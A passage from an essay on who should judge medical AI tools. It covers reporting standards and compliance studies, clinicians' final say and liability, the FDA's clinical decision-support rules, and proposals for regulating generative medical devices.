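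Results can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is, in a region where a factory has been poisoning one neighbourhood. When a scan is unclear, the program rightly leans towards judging the cancer serious if the patient lives there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still leans the same way, and some patients have operations they do not need. They point out that aspirin, by contrast, works the same way year after year, and that many programs change as they take in new data. A manufacturer could prevent that by freezing the software, but this would not help in the factory example, where the error came from a change in the neighbourhood.

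Defenders of the comparison can reply that drugs are less constant than this suggests. A drug's chemistry stays the same, but patients outside the trial may be older or have several illnesses, and antibiotics stop working where bacteria have become resistant. Grote acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how far drug trial results apply outside the trial. Grote also objects that good average performance does not guarantee a right answer for a particular patient, but this is equally true of drugs. London also asked for tests on several datasets and regular checks after a model enters use, and never claimed that one trial would be enough.

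The reply succeeds in part. Drugs and models differ only in degree, but the difference matters because evidence about a model covers fewer places and goes out of date sooner. How much sooner depends on the setting. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz describe a model that predicted circulatory failure in intensive care with an accuracy of up to 90%. Intensive care suits such a model because the measuring devices rarely change, strict rules govern treatment, and doctors know how to respond to its alarms. Grote and Buchholz contrast this model with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from online searches. In autumn 2013, heavy news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for it, and the estimates rose far too high. Most diagnostic tools probably fall between the two, which is one reason some people want every hospital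 to run its own tests.

The factory example also shows why the most important evidence comes from randomised trials, which compare similar groups treated with and without a program. After an unnecessary operation, nobody can tell that the tumour would never have caused trouble, and the patient may well be grateful. A program that causes overtreatment could therefore build up an excellent record and win experts' approval, which are two of Durán and Jongsma's four signs. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only such trials would reveal the problem. Their criticism supports London's demand for trials, although they meant it as a warning about opaque models.

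### What counts as proof

London argues that developers should test a model on several data sets that reflect the variety of real patients, and look for the conditions in which its accuracy drops. If a model does the same job as a doctor, researchers should compare the two directly. Before hospitals adopt a model, a trial should compare it with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, as researchers in Sweden did with software for reading mammograms. London does not say how many data sets are enough or how large an improvement to require.

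Researchers have written standards for each stage of this work. Most are reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose about a study. Others are appraisal tools, which help readers judge whether a study's methods are trustworthy.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the reporting guideline for studies that build or test a prediction model. Its developers chose the 27 items after two rounds of surveys, the second answered by 200 people, and a consensus meeting. Researchers must define the label, explain why they chose it, and say how and when they assessed it. If the label depends on somebody's reading of a scan, they must describe that person's qualifications. They must say where the patients came from, whom they excluded and, where it matters, what treatment the patients received. The treatment requirement would have obliged Caruana and colleagues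 to report how doctors had treated the pneumonia patients with asthma. Researchers must also report the model's performance with its margin of uncertainty, including for important groups of patients, and explain how they chose any threshold.

A team could satisfy all 27 items on the checklist with an honest account of a useless model. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not measure quality, and they write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

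Many of the same people produced *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging quality. It contains 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. They compare building a model to manufacturing a drug, which happens once but can be followed by many tests. Accuracy figures may therefore be trustworthy for a badly built model or misleading for a well-built one.

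A reader using PROBAST+AI checks whether researchers assessed the label the same way for everyone and without knowing the model's inputs. The reader also checks whether the patients were representative and whether each input would be available when the model is used. The pneumonia records would raise concern on both counts, since they left out patients treated at home and included measurements from after the decision to admit. Other questions look for errors such as using too small a sample or measuring ranking but not calibration. The reader then rates the concern as low, high or unclear, and separately rates how well the model suits their own purpose.

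STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, is the reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. These studies compare a tool's answers with a reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of who has the disease. STARD-AI extends an older checklist under which authors justify their reference standard, describe who could take part, and count the right and wrong results. *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) describes a tool that readers can use to appraise such a study. The tool's latest version introduces the idea of an ideal accuracy trial, and readers now rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the study as a whole.

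DECIDE-AI, by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues (2022), covers a tool's first use in patient care. At this stage researchers study safety and how clinicians work with the tool, which accuracy figures from old records cannot show.

The last two guidelines, both from 2020, cover clinical trials. Samantha Cruz Rivera, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues wrote SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the ordinary reporting rules. Researchers must state which patients could enter the trial and, separately, what data were good enough for the software, such as the minimum resolution of an image. They must also name the software version, explain how its output affected decisions, and describe any analysis of its errors or justify not having done one.

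These standards make evidence easier to check, but they do not certify tools or set a minimum accuracy, so someone must still decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### How well researchers comply

In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Nearly all the trials tested language models, for purposes ranging from patient education to support for doctors' decisions. The trials had 24,150 participants in total, but half the trials had 100 or fewer.

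| What the trial report should explain | Reports that explained it in full |
|---|---|
| How the trial dealt with poor or missing input data | 0 of 72 |
| What input data were acceptable, and who checked | 3 of 73 (4%) |
| The version of the software | 17 of 74 (23%) |
| How people and the software interacted over the input | 25 of 74 (34%) |
| The software's errors and how researchers found them | 27 of 74 (36%) |
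| Whether others can obtain the software or its code | 31 of 74 (42%) |

Ko and colleagues gave a report credit for an item only if it answered every question they had drawn from that item, so some of the other 57 reports may have named a version without saying whether it changed during the trial. Some items also fit chatbots poorly, because the guideline was written with more conventional software in mind.

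Earlier reviews found better reporting overall, but with the same weak points. Ko and colleagues cite a review of 65 AI trials in which the typical report met 90% of the checklist, and another in primary care that found 65% of the applicable items adequately reported. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025), which covered 19 published trials and 21 trial plans, found too little information about input data, performance errors and access to the software. The gaps appeared in both the plans and the published reports, so some of the problems start before a trial enrolls anyone.

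Studies of prediction models are reported no better. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies of models that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare. The machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, and studies using conventional statistics met 38.1% of the older TRIPOD checklist. None of the studies fully explained how its sample size was chosen. All 53 appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed, so the researchers were not ignoring the new rules, but readers can still learn little from these reports about models built in a hurry for a deadly disease.

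Adherence to TRIPOD+AI varies in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found that 28 studies of cancer patients met 60% of the guideline on average, ranging from 48% to 73%. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* cites a check of joint replacement study abstracts against four of the guideline's criteria. No abstract met all four, and fewer than one in five gave a margin of uncertainty for the model's performance. Comparing such percentages is risky because reviewers often score compliance in different ways, as *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* points out.

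*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care. It rated the reporting as good in 41 studies, and 64 gave an AUC or an equivalent measure. Only 38 reported calibration, and just three tested a model prospectively, on patients followed forward in time. Nearly all these models therefore fall short of London's own standard, however accurate they are on old records.

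That is a serious problem for the view, because London asks patients to accept a tool that nobody can explain, in return for strong public evidence that it works. Better compliance with CONSORT-AI would help, but it would not be enough for language models. Only nine of the trial reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed cited the guideline, and even those had large technical gaps. The guideline also has no item for the standing instructions that developers give a language model, or for the settings that control how it produces its answers. Both can change what the model tells a doctor, so a trial report could follow every item and still leave a hospital unable to tell whether it is buying the system that the researchers tested.

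## The view that the treating clinician decides

Trials and accuracy tests describe groups of patients, so someone has to judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. Many doctors think this should be the clinician treating that patient. On this view, a model's output is advice. The model may have an excellent test record, and it may use correlations that nobody can explain, but its output should guide care only after the clinician decides that it fits the case. American law relies on the same idea when it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device because a clinician can check the advice.

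### Why the last word might belong to a clinician

A model can use only what somebody recorded. A doctor may also have noticed that a patient seems confused, or may know that nobody at home would call an ambulance if the patient got worse. Facts like these can change what a correlation means. For example, the sepsis model's dip in risk at high fevers may reflect doctors waiting for fever medicine to work. A doctor who knows that a particular child has had no fever medicine therefore has good reason to ignore the dip.

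Doctors also owe a duty to each patient, whereas a model is trained to reduce its total error across thousands of people. It can do badly for a few unusual patients without raising that total much. And patients want different things, so even when everyone believes a warning, someone has to decide with the patient or family what to do about it.

Finally, a doctor can be held accountable for a decision. A patient can ask the doctor for reasons, complain to the licensing board, or sue, but can't do any of this to a computer program. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Any liability must therefore fall on a person or an organisation.

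The case for letting the clinician decide has a limit, because overruling a model makes decisions more accurate only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where it is overruled. Suppose a model is right about 90 patients in 100, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of the 100. At most 10 of those decisions can correct a mistake, so at least 10 introduce one, and the doctor at best breaks even.

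A doctor needs much less evidence to overrule the model when doing so guards against the far worse error. If a missed death counts as 30 times as bad as a false warning, as it did in the pneumonia project, a doctor should keep a "low risk" patient in hospital when the patient's chance of dying is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. The argument for letting the clinician decide is therefore strongest when a doctor has specific information and overrules the model to be more cautious, and much weaker when the doctor simply trusts his or her own judgement more.

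### What medical bodies say

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main national organisation of American doctors, published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA suggests that clinicians ask what the software does, what evidence supports it and what would happen if it failed. They should then decide what the software may do, under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome.

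This is closer than one might expect from a doctors' organisation to the view that proven performance is enough, because it allows software to gain authority as evidence builds up. The following month, the AMA drew a firmer boundary by distinguishing software that supports care from the practice of medicine in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, and by ruling out licences for AI in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The two positions are compatible if software may do more of the work while a person or institution stays answerable for it.

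The AMA also wants doctors to be able to judge a tool. The Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care* describes a policy that clinical AI must give explanations doctors can understand, and that independent third parties, not the developers, should check whether it does. Under the policy, trade secrets should not override a doctor's ability to assess the output. Physicians Practice (2026) reported that AMA delegates agreed in June 2026 to work with developers, regulators and specialist societies on standards for how decision-support tools should cite and test the evidence behind their advice.

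The boards that license doctors are at an earlier stage. The Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group in October 2026 to begin drafting recommendations on clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). In November, the federation and the AMA published a joint report on accountability, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*.

Some state legislatures have gone further than the professional bodies, whose guidance is voluntary. KFF reports that California passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Eight states limited health insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based solely on an automated system's output. Polling found that more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does the final review. Because this is evidence of what reassures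 people, researchers have tested in separate experiments whether such reviews catch errors.

### How American law relies on the clinician

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including much medical software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

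1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
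4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first condition excludes every model that analyses X-rays, mammograms or heart tracings. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software that advises patients or their families is also a device under the third condition.

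The second condition limits which correlations exempt software may use. The FDA accepts information about a patient if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. In one of its examples, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, the program becomes a device that the agency does intend to regulate, even if the variants make it more accurate. In practice, the exemption combines the clinician's judgement with a requirement that correlations make medical sense, and the FDA oversees software that uses newly discovered predictors.

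The fourth condition is the most important. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients, and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. They should describe the data well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the output should also show relevant facts and identify anything missing or unexpected.

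### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Under the previous version, from 2022, software failed the third condition if it recommended one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of several options (Mondaq, 2026). Critics thought this interpretation was narrower than Congress had intended. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, was among those who worried that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid regulation.

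Software that gives a single recommendation still officially fails the third condition. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. As Mondaq points out, the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. A doctor who sees a single option has nothing on the screen to compare it with, and may be less likely to notice a wrong answer.

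The agency also moved its discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or one's own better judgement. Both were part of its reasoning about the third condition and now fall mainly under the fourth. A corrected version on January 29 deleted a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The move has little practical effect, because the FDA still holds that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also concludes that the overall approach is the same, and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

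The FDA's examples show roughly where the line is. The heart program would be a device if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. Any program that analyses patient records to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is also a device.

### A program on each side of the line

Two of the FDA's examples show what the fourth condition requires. One program uses a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details to list treatments for end-stage kidney failure. The other uses a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, to list possible follow-up steps after a yearly mammogram. It meets the first condition because it uses the radiologist's written findings and doesn't analyse the image itself. Both programs offer several options to a professional who has time to consider them.

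| What the clinician can check | Kidney failure treatments | Follow-up after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Stated | Stated |
| Inputs | Stated, with requirements for data quality | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis of the advice | Named clinical guidelines, with information on the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with too little detail on the patients or on whether the test data were independent |
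| Reasons for this patient's result | How the patient matches the guidelines, and any missing data | No information on which variables mattered most |
| Status | Not a device | Device |

The mammogram program might be the more accurate of the two. It counts as a device because the clinician cannot see enough to question it, and its developer could perhaps change that by disclosing more. The kidney program is easier to check because the experts who wrote the guidelines have already judged which facts should guide treatment, so the doctor only has to confirm that the program applied their rules correctly. With the mammogram program, the doctor would have to judge correlations that a computer found.

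A list of the most important variables would help doctors spot a faulty recommendation. If the list showed that a pneumonia program had rated a patient low risk partly because of asthma, most doctors would see that something was wrong. But for a neural network, such a list usually only approximates how the program produced its result. The FDA allows developers to describe machine learning as their general approach and does not require a model that people can read in full. Doctors may therefore be reviewing a simplified account of the recommendation.

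Qualifying under the law also depends on what the developer intends, which is easier to establish than what doctors do. The FDA notes that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to check whether their design meets the fourth condition, but it does not recommend that every developer measure how often clinicians notice a wrong recommendation. A program with excellent documentation that busy doctors never open could therefore qualify and reach them without any regulator having examined the program.

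### Who pays when the decision is wrong

An American patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and that this caused harm. Suppose a program rates a pneumonia patient with asthma as low risk, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies. As in Yoon's COVID-19 example, the doctor is more exposed to liability if the screen listed asthma as a reason for the low rating than if it showed only a number. If it showed only a number, the family may sue the developer instead.

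A claim against the developer usually depends on showing that the product was defective, and one wrong prediction doesn't prove that. Even a test that works as its maker described misses some people with the disease. The family might have a better case if the developer knew about the asthma pattern and failed to warn anyone. Finding that out could require access to the model and its training records.

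Suppose the program raises an alarm, the doctor thinks it is false, and the patient dies. If most of the program's alarms are false, as in the earlier screening example, the doctor had good reason to doubt this one, even though the decision looks careless in hindsight. A court that looks only at this case could easily miss that reason.

If courts mainly hold doctors liable for overruling software, doctors will tend to follow it against their own judgement, and their review will be worth little. They will tend to ignore good advice if courts mainly hold them liable for following it. The AMA told the White House in 2025 that worries about liability were making doctors hesitate to adopt AI, and it asked for limits on doctors' liability for the software's errors.

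The AMA's requests have since become more specific. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, describes a framework that divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. On November 9, 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the delegates also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the doctor, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

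The AMA represents doctors, whom these laws would protect, and its proposals are hard to reconcile with part of the argument for leaving the decision to doctors, which is that they answer for the result. If a doctor could ignore a correct alarm without risking liability, the patient might have nobody to hold responsible. A narrower rule would avoid this problem. Disagreeing with software would not in itself count as negligence, but a court could still ask whether the doctor had examined the patient properly and had a sensible reason for disagreeing.

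### Providers and developers

In October 2026 the argument moved to generative tools, which produce new text or images, after the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* counts more than 500 responses. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

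Hospitals had taken a similar position before. In December 2025 the American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organisations, asked the FDA to set standards requiring vendors and developers to evaluate their devices after sale, with stricter demands for riskier products. The device industry was more reluctant. According to MedTech Dive, Mark Leahey, the chief executive of the trade group MDMA, thought continually learning models might need special monitoring. The group thought models that stay fixed after release may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale.

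The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the business case. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI developers, as well as health systems. The Chamber supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules, and warns that badly designed rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

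A developer knows what data the model learned from and can test it on far more cases than any doctor will see. But a developer doesn't control whether a hospital uses the tool on the right patients or whether a doctor enters the correct blood pressure. If developers had to pay for every bad outcome, they would pay for some mistakes that only clinicians could have prevented.

British evidence suggests that dissatisfaction with the law extends well beyond doctors. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission on AI in health care, which received 761 responses from patients, clinicians, companies, academics and others. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion, and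 it is much easier to agree that the law has gaps than to agree on who should pay. Respondents also wanted humans to keep overseeing clinical decisions, so many probably want a clinician in charge but are unsure what the clinician should be liable for.

### Responsibility without the means to check

One objection is that it is unfair to blame doctors for errors they could not have found. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors are held responsible for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. A doctor doesn't have time to inspect millions of training records, and reading the published tests would not reveal a fault the developers had missed.

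Federal anti-discrimination law has drawn the same complaint. A 2024 rule covers clinical algorithms, and Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, said that if a doctor's algorithm discriminates against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". That overstates the duty the AMA itself describes, which is to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm. But even reasonable efforts require some information about how the model performs for different groups of patients, which a doctor usually has to get from the developer or the hospital.

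Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that responsibility should match what each person can check. The AMA's October framework follows this principle by assigning accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor can check that the patient belongs to the group the tool is for, that the inputs are correct and that the result fits the examination. Only the developer can know that a label was badly chosen or that an update changed the model's behaviour. The hospital decides which tool to buy and how much time doctors get to consider its output.

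This answers the charge of unfairness, provided that developers disclose enough for a court to work out who could have prevented the error. It does less for patients, because dividing up the blame for an error does not prevent it. The difficulty is greatest in emergencies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support, but the agency's point about time does not depend on it. A doctor with a minute to respond to a sepsis alarm can look at the patient again but cannot study how the developers tested the model, so somebody else must have done that beforehand.

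## The view that regulators decide

On the fourth view, a public authority should do that checking. Before a company sells a device, the authority should decide whether the evidence is good enough for the device's stated purpose, and it should be able to take the device off the market if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all regulate medical devices in roughly this way, and all are changing the rules for AI.

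### Why a public authority

Even an attentive doctor sees too few cases to find out whether a program works. Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year, 10 of which show cancer, with a program that misses 15% of cancers, though its maker promises only 5%. The radiologist should expect one or two misses a year instead of one every two years, and may not hear about them until much later. In about one year in five, the program would miss none. A regulator that required a test on 400 cancers would see about 60 misses instead of the promised 20, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

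Patients are in an even weaker position, since most of them will encounter the program only once. The maker could run the large test, but it has reasons to be optimistic. It earns nothing until the product sells, and it chooses the test patients, the threshold and the comparison. The result can mislead even if nobody lies. For example, a team that tries ten versions on the same test patients and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works on new patients.

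Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for a careful trial may lose sales to a rival that promises more on weaker evidence. If the law requires the same evidence from both, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage. Journals have tried to get similar results with voluntary checklists, but compliance has been poor. A regulator can block a product from sale, inspect a factory, and read test data that a company would never show a hospital.

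This is a strong argument for having a regulator, but it does little to settle how much evidence the regulator should demand, which is what most of the dispute is about.

### What a regulator judges

Regulators start from a program's intended use. A program that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list does limited harm when it misses one, since the radiologist still reads every image. If the maker sold the same program to decide which X-rays nobody needs to read, a missed case could mean a patient goes home with an untreated disease, so the maker would need much stronger evidence.

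For several years the FDA also recommended a three-part test, which an international forum of device regulators had drawn up in 2017:

1. There must be a valid clinical association, meaning good evidence that the software's output is linked to the condition.
2. The software must process its inputs correctly and reliably, which regulators call analytical validation.
3. The output must achieve its purpose in the intended patients and setting, which they call clinical validation.

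The third part of the test depends heavily on the intended use. The pneumonia model would have passed all three parts if its stated purpose had been to predict deaths under usual care. If the purpose had been to decide whom to send home, the developers would have needed evidence about patients who went home, and they had none. The test would have exposed this problem only if the regulator had noticed that the evidence was about deaths under usual care.

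The evidence for IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist reading them, matched its purpose better. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on patients at ten American primary care practices, the setting where its maker meant doctors to use it. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. They had fixed the pass marks in advance, which required a judgement about how many missed cases were tolerable. The program had to reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and it scored about 87% and 91%.

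The FDA withdrew its guidance containing the three-part test in January 2026 and did not introduce a new general test. American makers now work from the legal standard, reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and from requirements for particular types of device. In January 2025 the FDA had also published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that the AMA welcomed the draft's advice on labelling and on communicating test results, while another group pointed out that the draft encouraged monitoring after sale but did not require it. European guidance still uses essentially the same three-part test, so a company that sells in both markets will probably keep collecting evidence for all three parts.

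### The American routes to market

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. The class, and whether a similar device is already on sale, determine how much evidence a company has to provide.

| Route | Devices that use it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from review | Most Class I (low-risk) devices and some others | Nothing before sale, though general rules on manufacturing and labelling usually apply |
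| 510(k) | Mostly Class II (moderate-risk) devices that resemble one already on sale | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | That general rules, plus any special requirements for this type of device, reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | Class III (high-risk) devices | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, usually including clinical studies |

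More than 96% of AI devices go through the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7. The maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. The maker can often do this with stored images or records, without following new patients.

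The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. In principle, small losses could add up along the chain. If each program were 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor would miss 10 more cancers in every 100 than the original. The FDA can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for a type of device, and it often asks for tests with radiologists. But equivalence alone does not show that the first program in the chain helped anyone.

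Some companies want even less review. In early 2026, the FDA took comments on a petition to exempt certain radiology software from the 510(k) process (American College of Radiology, *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*, 2026). The petition covered programs that detect or diagnose disease from images and programs that alert staff to urgent cases.

### Changes approved in advance

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again. This rule suits machine learning poorly because developers may want to retrain a model whenever they have more data. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the original application.

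In a plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a stroke program might plan to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. It would state which scans it will use for retraining, keep others for testing, and promise to release the new version only if sensitivity stays above a fixed level. If the version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. The maker cannot use a plan to turn the stroke program into one that diagnoses tumours, because that would change the intended use.

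Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them and the FDA issued guidance. They are a sensible compromise, since a maker commits to a test before knowing the result. They work much less well when nobody can predict what will change. For example, a company that builds its device on another developer's language model may find that the developer has altered the model.

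### How much evidence authorised devices have

Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The summaries were unclear about the rest. Among the 505, only 41 studies followed patients forward in time and only 12 were randomised. These figures partly measure disclosure, because a company may have given the FDA confidential evidence that the summary leaves out. But a doctor who wants to know how a device was tested has only the summary to rely on.

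Recalls are another sign of trouble. In 2025 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale studied 950 authorised AI devices and found that 60 of them had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* reports their finding that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested. One of the researchers said that AI not tested on people beforehand is in effect tested on them when it is used.

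The recall figures need careful reading because, under American device law, a recall can be a software correction that staff install without removing anything, and one faulty device can account for several recalls. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, so more people can report a fault. The study therefore does not prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls. It is still a bad sign that so many faults came to light within months, because faults that appear so quickly in ordinary use might well have appeared in a modest study beforehand.

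### Examining generative devices like doctors

MedTech Dive counts more than 1,500 authorised devices with an AI component. None are generative, but generative products are getting close to authorisation. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names them as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Breakthrough status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

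An older program might look only for a collapsed lung, so a regulator can test it on X-rays with and without one. A report drafted by generative AI could mention hundreds of findings in any combination and wording. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions and does not commit the agency to any action. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's warning that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing.

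#### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information (such as a risk score), through directing somebody to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this with the usual method for device safety, which multiplies the likelihood of harm by its severity. The comparison works only if supervision makes harm less likely. A program that only displays a risk score could do as much damage as one that acts alone if busy doctors always follow the score.

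Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. A developer could therefore locate its product on both axes and still not know what to submit.

#### The examination

Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and undergo later checks, without having to prove themselves on every case they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI medical devices, with two stages before sale. In the first, which it calls benchmarking, the maker would put the device through standard tests without patients. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five things to assess: clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour, communication, and whether performance holds up in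 different groups of patients. Safety behaviour includes recognising a dangerous situation and passing it to a human.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device under realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, a maker might use past patients' records, a silent trial, actors playing patients, a panel of clinicians who review the outputs, or a randomised trial. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that a full study of new patients would not always be necessary. The maker would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying general-purpose model.

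Two differences between language models and doctors weaken the comparison. An examination is a good test of a doctor partly because people who can answer hard questions about pneumonia can almost always do easier things too, such as give the same answer when they see the same notes twice. Language models can answer the hard questions and still be inconsistent, as the pilot in which clinical agents changed their answers to identical cases suggests. Doctors also spend years under supervision after the examination. Clinical confirmation would have to make up for both differences, so it matters a good deal whether makers can satisfy that requirement with old records alone.

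#### How good is good enough

The FDA suggests that reviewers might compare a device with the agreed opinion of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a clinician of median performance. The agency also asks whether the comparison should be with specialists or generalists, and whether to test the device alone or together with the clinician who will use it.

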